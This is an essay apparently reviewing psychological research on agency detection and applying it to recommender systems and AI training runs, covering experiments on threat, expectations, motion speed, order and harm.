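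The second condition depends on the user's plans as well as the software. Companies often keep their exact measures secret, but Crook argues that the systems behave as if maximising something close to time spent, because advertisers pay for attention. Such a measure counts welcome and regretted minutes equally. Suppose someone means to watch for 30 minutes and watches for 90. The first 30 minutes raise the measure without conflict, but the other 60 raise it only because she abandons her plan. The recommender is therefore harmless to her for the first 30 minutes and adversarial after that. Crook accepts that the condition holds only where use is excessive by the user's own standards.

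For the third, Crook cites Hasan and colleagues, who found that recommenders contributed to excessive use of video sites, and Cao and colleagues, who linked personalization to addictive behaviour on social media. He considers goal-directedness, flexibility and learned strategies the most plausible explanation. But a huge catalogue or automatic playback might also keep people watching, and neither requires an agent. Separating these influences would require comparing feeds that differ only in how they select videos.

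Crook calls the fourth condition the most contentious, because it is unclear what recognising a system as an agent consists of, and such recognition is hard to measure. He supports the condition with experiments in which people's responses to a system changed depending on how researchers described it. He calls this "merely suggestive evidence", and it does not come close to showing that users would watch less if they recognised an agent.

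Another reason for doubt is that a gambler can know exactly how a slot machine makes money and keep playing. Crook could reply that this knowledge is explicit, whereas he means an implicit recognition that comes before any considered opinion. But then someone who accurately describes a recommender and keeps scrolling may still count as not having recognised it, which makes it hard to say what would disprove the condition.

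His version for readers who think recognition comes in degrees makes this worse. In it, "recognition" means recognition to the degree required to negotiate the system's agency, so anyone whose goals suffer has, almost by definition, not recognised it enough.

The fourth condition could be met even if the failure to recognise an agent explains little of the harm. Suppose recognising the recommender would have cut the 90 minutes to 85. The harm would have been less severe, so the condition is met, but the failure accounts for only 5 of the 60 unwanted minutes. Crook presents his mechanism as one contributor alongside brain mechanisms, social pressures and platform design. He asks for experiments that vary the cues by which people recognise agents, and predicts that users who recognise an agent will be more careful.

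### Chatbots have no bodies either

A chatbot has no body and usually speaks only when somebody writes to it, so it should do as badly as a recommender on two of Crook's recognition dimensions. Yet people thank chatbots and apologise to them. Macrine (2026), in *The Embodied Hijack*, argues that fluent conversation makes people infer a living speaker, because until recently only living beings could converse fluently. She predicts that how strongly people respond this way will depend on how closely a system's signals match those of a living speaker, whatever they believe about the system. This hypothesis about chatbots still needs testing, but the way people already treat chatbots is evidence against the simple claim that people miss whatever lacks a body.

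Conversation probably belongs among the properties by which Crook thinks people recognise agents, but his list of four omits it. He accepts that people may overestimate some AI systems and underestimate others, or do both with the same system in different contexts. His argument still holds if it covers only optimizers that neither look alive nor talk. The odd consequence is that a company could make users far more likely to sense an agent by putting a chat window in front of its recommender, without changing the selection of videos.

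### From recommenders to training runs

A training run doesn't look alive or talk, so the narrower claim seems to apply to it. But Crook writes about systems that people use, so applying his argument to training runs is an extrapolation.

A training run arguably contains an agent that people could miss. In *Discovering Agents*, Kenton, Kumar and colleagues (2022) define agents roughly as systems that would adapt their behaviour if their actions affected the world differently. Suppose somebody alters a heater so that it cools the room. The thermostat still switches it on when the room is cold, so the thermostat alone is not an agent. Its designers would have built it differently had they known about the change, so the thermostat together with the process that created it does count as an agent. By the same reasoning, Kenton and colleagues count the process of reinforcement learning, which trains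 a system by rewarding it, as an agent. The finished system generally isn't one, because its parameters no longer change.

This also complicates the recommender case. Suppose cliffhangers stop keeping viewers on a site. A recommender with fixed parameters may go on favouring them until it is next trained. By Kenton and colleagues' definition, the agent behind the feed includes the training process, so a user who experiments with her feed for an evening may be testing only the trained recommender, which isn't an agent on its own. Kenton and colleagues set out to identify agents from causal experiments, and we can't infer from their definition whether ordinary observers would notice one.

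On Crook's dimensions, a training run might look more like an agent than a recommender does. It is at least as goal-directed. It also seems more autonomous and temporally coherent, because once started it continues without anyone prompting each step, and each step begins where the last one ended. But people can miss an optimizer only if they encounter it, and most people never encounter a training run, so their not noticing one doesn't count as missing it.

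The people who watch training runs are engineers, who know that an optimizer is running because they started it. The computer scientist Stuart Russell told Scientific American that AI researchers have "for decades, viewed all systems as agents", some of them very simple. That is a professional convention and may not describe what an engineer senses while looking at a falling line on a chart. Engineers are more likely to be wrong about what the run has produced than about whether an optimizer is running. They could overlook a mesa-optimizer inside the trained model, for instance, but giving it a body would not make its internal search easier to see.

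Crook's conditions also fit most training runs badly. People don't form a habit of using a training run, and neglecting their health doesn't lower a model's error on labelled photographs. The conditions do apply when people's behaviour affects the measure, as when a recommender retrains on its users' reactions. Extending them to training is plausible in that case, but the user, measure and harm are the ones Crook already describes.

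Fields and Levin's argument transfers more easily because it doesn't require anyone to interact with the system. They suggest that researchers might model evolution as a "meta-agent" that searches among possible organisms without knowingly pursuing particular ends. A training run searches among possible settings of a model's parameters in a broadly similar way. If people overlook evolution's search because they can't perceive the space in which it happens, they may overlook a training run's search for the same reason. This remains an analogy until someone tests whether observers notice either one.

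## The case that no evolved detector exists

Guthrie and Barrett think that evolution made people quick to see agents, and Crook thinks recommenders go unnoticed because they don't set off people's automatic response to agents. Other researchers doubt that evolution gave people any special bias toward seeing agents. They point to experiments that looked for the bias and didn't find it, and they offer other explanations of why people sometimes sense an agent where there is none.

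### Frightening people in the laboratory

If people evolved the bias because missing a predator was so harmful, frightened people should report more agents than calm ones. Maij and colleagues tested this in six experiments with 233 people, mostly students in Amsterdam, and analysed the answers of 219. Four experiments used the walking figure made of dots. In another, participants judged whether geometric shapes were moving intentionally, and in the last they listened for a man's voice saying numbers in Dutch in white noise.

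| Experiment | People analysed | Threat, and comparison | Task | Anxiety on a 1–5 scale (threat, comparison) | Overall lean |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1a | 30 | Pictures of snakes and guns; skydivers and fireworks | Walking figure | Not measured | "No agent" |
| 1b | 32 | Pictures of snakes and guns; dirty toilets and cockroaches | Walking figure | 1.87, 2.00 | "No agent" |
| 2a | 31 | Music by Penderecki; music by Grieg | Walking figure | 2.55, 1.87 | "No agent" |
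| 2b | 58 | Same music, a separate group for each | Walking figure | Not reported | "No agent" |
| 3 | 37 | Same music | Moving shapes | 1.49, 1.13 | "Intentional" |
| 4 | 31 | Virtual dark basement; virtual alien desert | Voice in noise | 2.82, 1.80 | "No agent" |

Threat did not make people significantly more willing to report an agent in any of the six experiments. In the five with a human figure or voice, participants had a strict criterion, meaning that they leaned toward saying nobody was there.

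The shapes gave a different result. Participants saw intention in 96% of the clips that an animator had designed to look intentional, 55% of the clips with random movement and 10% of those with mechanical movement. Maij and colleagues describe the bias toward seeing intention as close to zero, but putting these percentages directly into the formula gives a criterion of about −0.66. Most of the false alarms came from the random clips, where the shapes could not touch one another, so some viewers may have thought they were dodging each other.

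Threatening music also made participants worse at distinguishing intentional movement from other movement, but it didn't change their criterion for calling movement intentional. A researcher who counted only false alarms could have mistaken this loss of sensitivity for evidence that fear makes people see agents.

Defenders of the detection device can reply that the threats were weak, and for some of the experiments they are right. Experiment 1a did not measure anxiety, and participants in Experiment 1b found snakes and guns no more frightening than dirty toilets, so neither result is strong evidence against the device. The virtual basement did frighten people, although their average anxiety stayed below the middle of the scale, and they reported slightly fewer voices there than in the desert. But they answered only 59% of the trials correctly, not far above guessing.

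Maij and colleagues answer that a "hypersensitive" device should react even to a small rise in anxiety. That is a fair objection to the name, but people could still have a less sensitive device that reacts only to serious danger. They also concede that the threats had nothing to do with the agents. For example, a picture of a gun doesn't make a walking figure made of dots more dangerous.

Participants also lost nothing by missing an agent, whereas error management theory is about errors that do unequal harm. But fining people heavily for misses and lightly for false alarms would not settle whether they have an evolved bias, because any sensible person would then say "agent" more often, with or without one. Maij and colleagues credit McKay with the point that a built-in bias shows only when the two mistakes carry the same penalty.

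Participants reported agents or intentions in 26% of the trials that contained none. Maij and colleagues take this as support for the weaker claim that people easily see agents in ambiguous material. The result doesn't support a bias toward detecting agents, because participants missed real figures and voices even more often.

### A forest with nobody in it

Szymanek, Nenadalová and Van Leeuwen (2024), in *Revisiting Feeling of Threat and Agency Detection*, made the agents themselves the threat. Participants spent five minutes in a dark, foggy virtual forest and pressed a button whenever they felt they had detected a "being". One group heard a recording that described the beings as hostile, and the other heard one that described them as neutral. Both recordings led participants to expect the same number of beings. The forest contained none, so every press was a false alarm. The researchers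 preregistered their hypotheses and planned analysis. The final sample was 199 people, after exclusions that included 28 for reasons related to guessing the study's purpose.

The hostile description raised people's reported anxiety (18.75 against 16.54 on a scale from 9 to 45). People who heard it also pressed the button more, 4.89 times on average against 3.08, but this difference of a little under 0.3 standard deviations fell just short of statistical significance (p = .060).

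That is weak evidence of an effect and even weaker evidence that there is none. Szymanek and colleagues had decided that an effect above 0.15 standard deviations would matter, and a further test could not rule out an effect of that size. Its 90% confidence interval ran from 0.34 to 3.19 extra presses for the hostile group, which excludes zero, although the test assumes a bell curve that the data did not follow. The researchers suspect they may have underestimated the influence of threat, and they cite earlier experiments by Nieuwboer and colleagues and by van Elk in which threatened people did detect more agents.

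Anxious participants pressed the button more often in both groups (r = 0.24). They rated their anxiety after leaving the forest, so sensing a being may have caused the anxiety rather than resulted from it.

Few participants saw anything that looked like a being. Their descriptions include 161 reports based on sound and 57 based on sight, and only three of the sight reports were of an actual figure. Some participants heard their own avatar's footsteps and thought somebody else was walking through the forest.

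Even a clear result would not have settled whether a general bias exists. Szymanek and colleagues point out that an evolved detector might react to any ambiguous noise, whether or not the person feels threatened. About 65% of participants pressed the button at least once, which could reflect such a detector or, equally, the fact that they had just heard a recording saying to expect beings. Because the forest contained no agents, the study has no hits or misses from which to calculate a criterion.

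So the experiments cast doubt on a bias triggered by fear, and those of Maij and colleagues cast some doubt on a constant one. None of the experiments shows that people lack an evolved ability to detect agents. Willard and Russell-Wilks, among the device's harshest critics, accept that even infants detect agents easily and quickly, but deny that people assume an agent whenever the evidence is unclear. They also reject Heider and Simmel's 1944 film as evidence of over-detection. Viewers told stories of anger and jealousy about its moving triangles and circle, but Heider and Simmel had made the shapes move like agents, and viewers knew the shapes weren't alive.

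### Expectations in place of a detector

Andersen explains false agents without any mechanism devoted to agents. He relies on predictive processing, the theory that perception combines the brain's expectations with sensory input and weights each by its estimated reliability. When someone hears a noise in the woods, the calculation is roughly

odds of an agent after the noise = odds before the noise × likelihood ratio

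with the likelihood ratio defined as it was for snakes and sticks. In good conditions the ratio is often far from 1, and the evidence settles the question. In fog or darkness it stays close to 1, so people end up believing more or less what they expected beforehand. Someone who has heard that a wood is haunted and walks through it at night has both a strong expectation and poor evidence.

This rule also determines the criterion. Suppose that a listener expects agents in a proportion p of cases, considers both mistakes equally bad, and says "agent" whenever an agent is more likely than not. With the bell curves used earlier, the criterion is

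c = ln[(1 − p) / p] / d′

where ln is the natural logarithm. If p is 50%, c is 0. Other expectations give these results:

| Expected share of agents | Quality of evidence | c | Hits | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 25% | Good (d′ = 1.5) | +0.73 | 51% | 7% |
| 25% | Poor (d′ = 0.5) | +2.20 | 3% | 1% |
| 75% | Good (d′ = 1.5) | −0.73 | 93% | 49% |
| 75% | Poor (d′ = 0.5) | −2.20 | 99% | 97% |

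When evidence is poor, a listener who expects few agents misses nearly all of them, while one who expects many sees them nearly everywhere, even though neither has an inborn bias. Real people probably don't follow the rule so exactly, but the example shows that expectations alone can produce a large difference in how often listeners detect agents.

Haselton and Nettle's cut-off for snakes depended on how common snakes are and how harmful each mistake is. Error management theory attributes the evolved bias to the harms, while Andersen attributes the bias to how common people think agents are, which they can learn. His theory therefore gives no reason to expect people to press the button more when they hear that the beings are hostile, since hostile beings are no more common than neutral ones.

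In *Agency detection in predictive minds* (2019), Andersen, Pfeiffer and colleagues tested both parts of the theory in another virtual environment without agents. People reported more agents when the researchers led them to expect more, and also when sensory input was less reliable. In *Effects of expectations and sensory unreliability on voice detection* (2024), Szymanek, Homan and colleagues used recordings that sometimes contained a voice, so they could also study misses. Listeners became stricter about reporting a voice when they expected fewer voices than there were, and more lenient when they expected more. Noise strengthened both effects, as the formula predicts. The formula also fits Maij and colleagues' finding that listeners became stricter as the noise got louder, provided those listeners expected a voice in fewer than half the trials.

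The most important result here is that some listeners were stricter about reporting voices, because a device that always errs toward agents would not by itself make people miss them. One objection is that participants who have just been told how many voices to expect may adjust their answers to match without hearing anything differently. The change in criterion would look the same whether their hearing changed or only their answers did.

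Evolution might also have supplied some of the expectations. Maij and van Elk note in *Evolved priors for agent detection* (2019), a commentary on Andersen, that a mind that only tried to avoid surprise would apparently stay in a completely dark room forever, because nothing there would surprise it. They suggest that people therefore begin life with some expectations, possibly including a readiness to detect agents. Szymanek, Nenadalová and Van Leeuwen mention the alternative that people acquire a general bias in childhood from growing up surrounded by other people. Experiments on adults could not easily distinguish an inborn bias from one that everybody learns early.

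Whether agency detection is evolved or learned hardly matters for abstract optimizers. Nobody is born expecting software to rank posts, and a child wouldn't learn to expect it from growing up among people and pets.

### What learned expectations would mean for software

These experiments concerned human figures, voices and imaginary beings, so applying their results to software is an extrapolation. If it holds, someone who has never heard of ranking algorithms expects almost no optimizers, and the screen gives her little evidence of one. She is like a listener who expects few voices and hears them through loud noise. She would miss the recommender mainly because she doesn't know about such systems, and its lack of a body would matter only because it makes the evidence poor.

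Knowledge could also improve the evidence people have. Szymanek, Senderecka and Hohol (2026) include traces that agents leave in the environment among the cues people use to detect them. The order of posts in a feed is such a trace, but only for someone who knows what a chronological feed would look like.

People should then miss optimizers less often as they gain experience, though not every kind of experience would help. In predictive processing, people revise their expectations when something surprises them. A good recommender seldom surprises its user, so she might scroll for years without learning that anything selects the posts. She could learn more from ten minutes with a friend's phone, where the different posts might surprise her. Researchers who measured experience only by hours of use might find no improvement and wrongly conclude that people can't learn to notice optimizers.

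The same mechanism could turn misses into false alarms through a change in expectation alone. Suppose news coverage convinces her that AI is behind everything. She may then see an algorithm at work in a chronological feed, a shuffled playlist or a shop window that an employee arranged.

How often she is wrong depends on how common optimizers are. If software ranks three quarters of the feeds she encounters and she calls all of them ranked, she is wrong about one in four. She could hardly do better with evidence as poor as in the table's bottom row. If software ranks only a quarter of them, she is wrong about three in four. The share changes as companies add recommenders to more products, so a feed she wrongly called ranked last year might be ranked this year.

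An evolved detector's criterion, by contrast, would stay lenient whatever people learned about feeds, because it would depend on harms their ancestors suffered. To distinguish the two theories, experimenters could tell people how many of the feeds in front of them are ranked and see whether both kinds of error change.

### When the belief comes first

Van Leeuwen and van Elk distinguish general religious beliefs, such as that God exists, from personal ones, such as that God appeared to the believer last night. People acquire general beliefs mostly from their culture. These beliefs lead them to seek experiences in which the agent they believe in might appear, and they then base personal beliefs on a sense of presence or an odd coincidence. Shtulman's *Do religious experiences shape religious beliefs or religious concepts?* describes agency detection in this model as a step between learning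 a religious idea and fully embracing it, rather than as the source of the idea.

Neither Maij and colleagues nor Szymanek, Nenadalová and Van Leeuwen found that people with stronger supernatural beliefs detected more agents, but both samples were mostly nonreligious. The result is also weak evidence against this model, in which believers look for a particular god in places where that god might plausibly appear. They would have no reason to see extra people among moving dots.

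Willard and Russell-Wilks object that the model, like Andersen's, doesn't explain where the first gods came from. If people sense gods because they already believe in them, somebody must have started believing for another reason. Atkinson (2024) defends the detection device and thinks critics have confused its use to explain how religion began with its use to explain how religion persists. Willard and Russell-Wilks reply that both uses require a bias that nobody has found.

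The question of origins is easy for recommenders, because engineers built them and users can learn about them from a newspaper. The model is useful here for its distinction between general and personal beliefs, since someone can be right about the first and wrong about the second. Suppose a woman has read that software selects her videos, and it then shows her an advertisement for the tent she mentioned at lunch. She concludes that her phone was listening. Software did choose the advertisement, but it may have done so because she looked at campsites the week before. Someone who had never heard of recommenders would probably call the advertisement a coincidence.

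By this account, people who know about an optimizer should recognise it more often but also blame it for more events that it didn't cause. A questionnaire that asks only whether software selects the posts people see would measure the improvement but not the new mistakes.

### Agents as explanations

Willard and Russell-Wilks start from explanation rather than perception. Believers rarely think that a god is lurking in the bushes, and someone who really suspected a predator would run away without considering what it wanted. In their view, people trying to explain a drought or a storm turn to minds partly because minds are familiar and partly because people can influence them. If a storm comes from someone's anger, it may be possible to calm that person down.

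One of their examples comes from the anthropologist Evans-Pritchard's work among the Azande. When a granary collapsed on some people, the Azande attributed it to witchcraft. They knew that termites had eaten through the structure, but they used witchcraft to explain why it fell at that moment and on those people.

Other explanations can replace supernatural ones. Willard and Russell-Wilks say that rainmaking rituals in China declined because people came to accept a scientific account of rain, not because anyone had shown that the rituals failed. They also cite Jackson and colleagues (2023), who found that supernatural explanations were more common for natural than for social phenomena across 114 societies. This fits the theory, since people usually have an ordinary explanation for what their neighbours do. But such patterns cannot show that a need for explanation first led people to believe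 in supernatural agents. The theory is also hard to refute unless researchers decide in advance which events need explaining. Otherwise, whenever people fail to infer an agent, the theory's defenders can say that those people were not puzzled.

For software, the theory implies that people will infer agents where something goes wrong, whether or not anything is optimizing. A viewer who enjoys her feed has nothing to explain, but a man who makes videos for the same site and loses half his audience overnight may decide that the algorithm is punishing him. He might then try to appease it by posting at certain hours, and keep doing so if his numbers happen to recover. The recommender has no body in either case, so its lack of a body doesn't explain why they react differently. He could just as easily come to believe that an algorithm was punishing him on a site with a purely chronological feed.

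An engineer watching a training run can explain the steady fall in error mechanically, so she doesn't need to attribute it to a mind. If the error suddenly jumped and nobody could say why, she might start talking about what the model was trying to do, even though the optimizer had been running all along and had worked better before the jump.

Andersen's theory and that of Willard and Russell-Wilks seem to disagree about what happens when people learn how recommenders work. Under Andersen's theory, people come to expect optimizers and should detect more of them. Under Willard and Russell-Wilks's, a mechanical explanation should make talk of agents unnecessary, as it did with rain. Both could happen to the same person. Willard and Russell-Wilks distinguish seeing that something pursues a goal from the more effortful step of attributing thoughts and desires to it. After reading how a recommender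 ranks videos, the video maker might be surer that it steers viewers toward watching longer, but stop thinking that it dislikes him. If researchers asked him only whether the algorithm was "an agent", he could answer yes or no.

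## Which cues make people infer an agent

Crook expects people to miss agents that lack the usual signs of agency, and Fields and Levin expect them to miss agents that act in spaces nobody can perceive. Both predictions would be strongest if people detected agency only from animate cues. Most of the relevant experiments use motion, the best-studied of those cues. In a smaller number, people infer an unseen agent from a neat arrangement or a loss of money.

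### Shapes that chase

Heider and Simmel showed viewers a film of a large triangle, a small triangle and a circle moving about. When asked only to say what happened, all but one viewer described the shapes as living beings, mostly people (Zhuzha, 2011, *Attributing Mind to Others*). One viewer wrote about a man waiting for a girl, who arrives with another man. Heider and Simmel asked other viewers what kind of person each shape was, and most found the large triangle aggressive and the circle timid. The free descriptions are better evidence, because asking what kind of person a shape is already suggests that it is a person.

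A triangle has no face or limbs, so viewers must have relied on how the shapes moved. In 1976 Bassili showed viewers a clip of two circles chasing each other. The timing of the movements, rather than the circles' positions on the screen, led viewers to see a meaningful interaction.

Researchers have since tested how well people can detect chasing. *Chasing the supernatural* describes a version in which the participant uses a mouse to steer one disc, the "sheep", among many identical discs. Another disc, the "wolf", pursues it, and the participant can avoid being caught only by working out which disc is the wolf. The wolf in such experiments usually follows a simple "heat-seeking" program. Ji, Ward and Green (2023) tried several kinds of chasing in *Realistic and complex visual chasing behaviors trigger the perception of intentionality* and concluded that more lifelike pursuit also looks intentional.

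A heat-seeking wolf is an optimizer under the broad definition because it moves closer to the sheep from wherever it starts, and resumes if something knocks it aside. Gradient descent did much the same when it moved the number w toward 3, except that its target stayed still. People readily see the wolf disc as hunting, but presumably wouldn't see a column of values for w that way. If experimenters drew w as a dot sliding along a line and occasionally moved the target, viewers might start to see a pursuit. The optimization would be the same whether w was shown as numbers or as a dot, so any difference in what people reported would come from the cues.

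Gao and Tang rank the signs of agency from rapid motion up to intentional commitment. If commitment means sticking with a chosen goal after another becomes more attractive, an observer could recognise it without seeing anything lifelike, for instance in a game of chess by post. But an abstract optimizer may not show this cue. A recommender that recalculates the best video at every step will drop one topic as soon as another scores higher, so it could optimize very well and still show little commitment to anything a user can see.

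### Moving at a human pace

*Bioelectric networks* claims that people recognise intelligence well only in medium-sized objects moving at medium speeds. *Timescale Bias in the Attribution of Mind* (Morewedge, Preston and Wegner, 2007) tested the role of speed, and proposed that people attribute the most mind to things that move at about human speed.

The researchers first asked 240 people, in three samples, to rate a selection of 22 targets, including humans, wolves, sloths, hummingbirds, vines and rocks. Each person marked one 115-millimetre line to show how fast a target moved and another to show how much it appeared to have a mind. Humans averaged 68 for movement and 108 for mind, and rocks averaged 13 and 6. The researchers then calculated the gap between each target's speed rating and the rating the same person gave humans. The wider the gap, the less mind people saw in the target, with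 average within-person correlations of −.50, −.44 and −.63 in the three samples.

Rocks and sunflowers hardly move and plainly don't think, so including them would help produce such a correlation even if nobody judged minds by speed. Morewedge and colleagues therefore also analysed the humans and animals alone. A curve peaking at middling speeds accounted for 37% of the variation in mind ratings, compared with 6% for a straight line. The animals' brain weights barely predicted the ratings. People may still have had other reasons to attribute more mind to wolves than to sloths, so the researchers next tested unfamiliar targets.

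In the next study, 63 students watched films of robots, plastic action figures and a rectangle that seemed to follow a circle. Each film had three versions: one at roughly the pace of a walking adult, one slowed to between 7% and 45% of that, and one sped up by a factor of 2.5 to 8. The students rated how conscious, intentional, thoughtful and intelligent each target seemed, and gave the highest ratings at the human pace and the lowest to the fast films. However, the fast films lasted 3 seconds on average and the slow ones 88 seconds, so the students had far less time to form an impression of the fast targets.

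In the third study, forty-nine students watched real pedestrians walk down a city street at about 2.4, 4.9 or 7.3 kilometres an hour, and judged how competent, intelligent and smart each walker was and whether the walker appeared to have a mind. Walkers at the ordinary pace scored highest. This held even for the first walker each student saw, so the students weren't simply comparing one walker with another.

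In their last study, Morewedge and colleagues showed 94 participants a 35-second animation of a purple blob oozing along a street and eating a stop sign, a car and a bicycle. The researchers varied only the speed of the people in the background, who moved at the blob's pace, about three times as fast, or a third as fast. Participants attributed the most mind to the blob when it moved at the same pace as the people.

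That design controls for the unequal film lengths and for any effect of absolute speed, but its result is the weakest of the four. The pattern accounted for about 4% of the variation in ratings, and the test statistic (F = 3.85) is almost exactly at the usual threshold for significance. The argument that the timescale bias depends on speed relative to humans rests mainly on this study.

Morewedge and colleagues suggest that thinking about a creature's mind is most useful when it moves at roughly our speed, because people can easily outmanoeuvre anything much slower, and anything much faster calls for a fixed response such as playing dead. This seems to conflict with the idea of a detector that always errs toward agents, since such a detector should pick up a very fast animal. The two could be compatible, though, because the ratings measured how much mind a target seemed to have, and someone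 can be sure that a wasp is an agent while thinking it has little intelligence.

If the bias is real and extends beyond visible motion, recommenders would seem less like agents because they act both too fast and too slowly. A recommender picks a video in a fraction of a second, and may change what a person watches over months. Morewedge and colleagues remark that a plant in a time-lapse film might seem to want sunlight. A user who watched six months of her own recommendations in half a minute might likewise sense more strongly that something was steering them, although nobody seems to have tried this.

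### Do ordinary walkers seem to have more mind, or just seem nicer?

The students in the street study rated walkers on intelligence and competence, which are flattering traits, so they may simply have preferred people who walked at a normal pace. *Timescale Halo* (Hernandez, Preston and Hepler, 2014) used unflattering traits to separate this explanation from the possibility that a normal pace makes people seem to have more mind. Scheming, for example, is unflattering but requires a mind. Walkers at a normal pace should seem more scheming, as well as more creative, if their pace makes them seem to have more mind, but less scheming if it only makes them more likeable.

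Hernandez and colleagues reused the original street videos, first in a pilot with 51 students and then in a main study with 96. All ratings were on a scale from 1 to 7.

| Rating | Slow walker | Average walker | Fast walker |
|---|---|---|---|
| Eight positive traits | 4.24 | 4.59 | 4.12 |
| Eight negative traits | 4.21 | 3.92 | 4.46 |
| Scheming | 4.11 | 3.92 | 4.47 |
| Clever | 4.60 | 4.54 | 4.53 |
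| Patient | 5.07 | 4.69 | 3.02 |
| Conscious (pilot) | 5.16 | 5.24 | 5.22 |

Students rated people who walked at an average speed higher on positive traits and lower on negative ones. How much students liked a walker statistically accounted for about 22% of the link between unusual speed and positive traits, and 63% of the link between unusual speed and negative traits. Hernandez and colleagues conclude that the timescale bias, at least for human targets, is a halo effect, in which a general liking for someone affects judgements of their unrelated qualities.

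The individual traits don't fit a halo effect perfectly either. Slow walkers seemed the most patient and fast walkers by far the least, which looks more like a sensible guess about why somebody is hurrying. The result for consciousness may be the strongest evidence against the timescale bias, because speed made almost no difference to how conscious the walkers seemed, and consciousness is the trait closest to simply having a mind.

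Another problem, raised in Zhuzha's undergraduate thesis, is that the original slow and fast walkers moved at speeds people seldom see on a street. When she used slow, medium and fast walkers within the normal range, the timescale bias disappeared. A single student project can't overturn the original result, and the bias might occur only at extreme speeds, but it would then apply to very few real pedestrians. Zhuzha also found that people attributed more mind to walkers they liked, which fits the halo explanation.

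Hernandez and colleagues acknowledge that they tested only human targets, so their study doesn't account for the robot and blob results. Dislike is a less obvious explanation when the target is a plastic Godzilla that walks too fast. Even so, the robot films differed greatly in length and the blob result was borderline, so the timescale bias is plausible but has only modest support. It is not a strong reason to think that people overlook software because it doesn't work at human speed.

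Speed might matter more for perceiving what an agent is doing than for inferring what it wants. In *Perceiving Animacy 'Right Now'*, participants focused on a visual search while clips played at normal or half speed, then answered a surprise question. Slowing the clips made people worse at naming the action, but no worse at inferring which of three trucks an agent preferred. The researchers suggest that inferring a preference relies more on general reasoning. If so, people could infer the goal of something whose movements they perceive poorly, provided they have a reason to think about it.

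### Agents inferred from order

An orderly arrangement, such as a row of neatly stacked blocks, can suggest an agent even when nothing moves and whoever made it has left. Haselton and Nettle's array of twigs was an imaginary example, and developmental psychologists have tested real ones. In *Early understandings of the link between agents and order*, Newman, Keil and colleagues (2010) report three experiments in which 12-month-olds associated agents with creating order and inanimate objects with creating disorder. The expectation persisted into the preschool years. Ma and Xu (2013) reported similar results.

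In experiments of this type, the researchers show a scene, hide it, and then reveal a tidy or untidy outcome. The infants don't see anyone tidy the scene, so their expectations can't depend on watching it happen. Although these expectations appear early, they may be learned rather than evolved. By their first birthday, infants have watched adults put away many toys and have probably never seen the wind tidy anything.

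Schachner and Kim (2018), in *Entropy, order and agency*, asked why people link order with agents. People might simply associate the two because they so often occur together, or they might reason about causes and infer an agent when nothing else could explain what they see. In the second case, people who have a good mechanical explanation should not infer an agent, however orderly the outcome.

They tested this with two staircases whose steps worked as a xylophone. Either a billiard ball or a cartoon character called Fred came out of a pipe at the top, behind a curtain, and participants heard five notes. The ball could only roll down, striking each step in turn, but Fred could move by himself. Rolling down produced a descending scale on one staircase and scrambled notes on the other, where the steps were in a jumbled order. Participants rated who had been there from −2 (definitely the ball)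 to +2 (definitely Fred). The researchers preregistered the experiment and analysed answers from 60 adults, after excluding another 34, mostly for failing questions about which step played which note.

| Staircase | Descending scale | Scrambled notes | Ascending scale |
|---|---|---|---|
| Steps in descending order | −0.72 | +1.20 | +0.82 |
| Steps in jumbled order | +1.07 | −0.43 | +0.87 |

The same descending scale led participants to infer the ball on one staircase and Fred on the other. They inferred Fred whenever the ball could not have made the sounds, even when the sounds were disordered. Order did not strengthen this inference. On the staircase with descending steps, where the ball could play neither the ascending scale nor the scrambled notes, participants inferred Fred slightly less strongly from the ascending scale than from the scrambled notes.

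A short calculation shows why order can count against an agent. Suppose a listener initially considers Fred and the ball equally likely. On the descending staircase the ball plays the descending scale every time. Even if Fred likes scales and plays this one half the time, the odds after hearing it are

P(scale | Fred) / P(scale | ball) = 0.5 / 1

so the probability that Fred was there falls from 50% to 33%. Scrambled notes rule out the ball completely, and should take that probability to 100%. The participants' average of +1.20 out of 2 suggests that they reasoned in this direction without being fully confident in it.

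This is good evidence that people can infer an agent without animate cues during the event, since the curtain hid everything and the notes were equally long whoever played them. But people had just watched Fred move on his own, and the experimenters had told them that he was one of only two possibilities. The experiment therefore shows that people can choose an unseen agent from a list, but not that they would have thought of one unprompted.

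As with the rainmaking rituals, another explanation, even a wrong one, can stop people from inferring an agent. A woman who wrongly believes that her feed is chronological already has a reason for the order she sees, just as the rolling ball explained the scale. If football takes over her screen, she may suppose that an important match is on.

Toddlers may infer unseen agents from much less than a pattern. In *Mind the Gap*, they watched a block slide toward a base and then a toy airplane start up. When a screen hid the start of the block's motion, they looked longest at endings in which the airplane started without contact or failed to start despite contact. They apparently took the block to be the cause. When they saw the block set off by itself, their looking times didn't differ between endings. One interpretation is that toddlers who couldn't see the block start moving assumed somebody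 had pushed it, though the looking times don't show this directly.

### Bad luck and awkward machines

The consequences of an event can also affect whether people see an agent behind it. *Agency Attribution in Infancy* describes two experiments in which six-month-olds watched a mechanical claw. The infants treated the claw as an agent after it stopped someone from reaching a goal, but not after it helped or made the same movements while opening or closing a box. The claw's motion was no more lifelike when it got in the way, so the infants must have responded to the harm.

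Adults show a related tendency to infer an agent more often after bad outcomes than after good ones. In 2009 Morewedge had people play an ultimatum game, in which one player proposes how to divide some money and the other accepts or refuses. Players were more likely to believe that their partner was a human rather than a computer after unusually mean offers than after unusually generous ones. This also happened when the human partner had no money at stake, which suggests that it wasn't simply due to a reasonable belief that humans are greedy. In further experiments with gambles, people more often suspected that another participant had influenced the outcome when they lost than when they won, although both outcomes were equally likely.

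Error management theory can explain this, since overlooking an enemy usually does more harm than overlooking a benefactor. Both this theory and Willard and Russell-Wilks's account imply that people are least likely to suspect an optimizer while they like its results. Even a viewer who later regrets spending her evening watching videos may blame herself, because she pressed play each time.

Machines also seem more like agents when they behave erratically. *Causes and consequences of mind perception* (2010) gives the example of a car, which seems mindless while it responds predictably but may seem to have a mind of its own once it lurches forward or stalls. Waytz and colleagues found that readers attributed more mind to robotic gadgets when they were described as unpredictable. Such behaviour need not serve any goal. Engineers try to remove erratic behaviour, so a recommender might seem less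 like an agent as they improve it, even if it became better at holding people's attention.

People infer agents from harm and erratic behaviour as well as from animate cues, but harm and erratic behaviour are poor guides to optimization. A broken car is erratic without pursuing anything, and a losing gamble may be pure chance. A user who relied on these cues would suspect a feed of optimizing when it crashed but not when it worked properly.

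### Seeing plots

Some people infer hidden agents more readily than others. Two 2016 studies by Douglas and colleagues found that people who attributed more agency and intention where neither was likely to exist also tended to believe more strongly in conspiracy theories. Conspiracy theorists typically never see the conspirators, only an event that seems too convenient or too terrible to be an accident, so this finding also suggests that people infer agents from cues other than bodies and motion.

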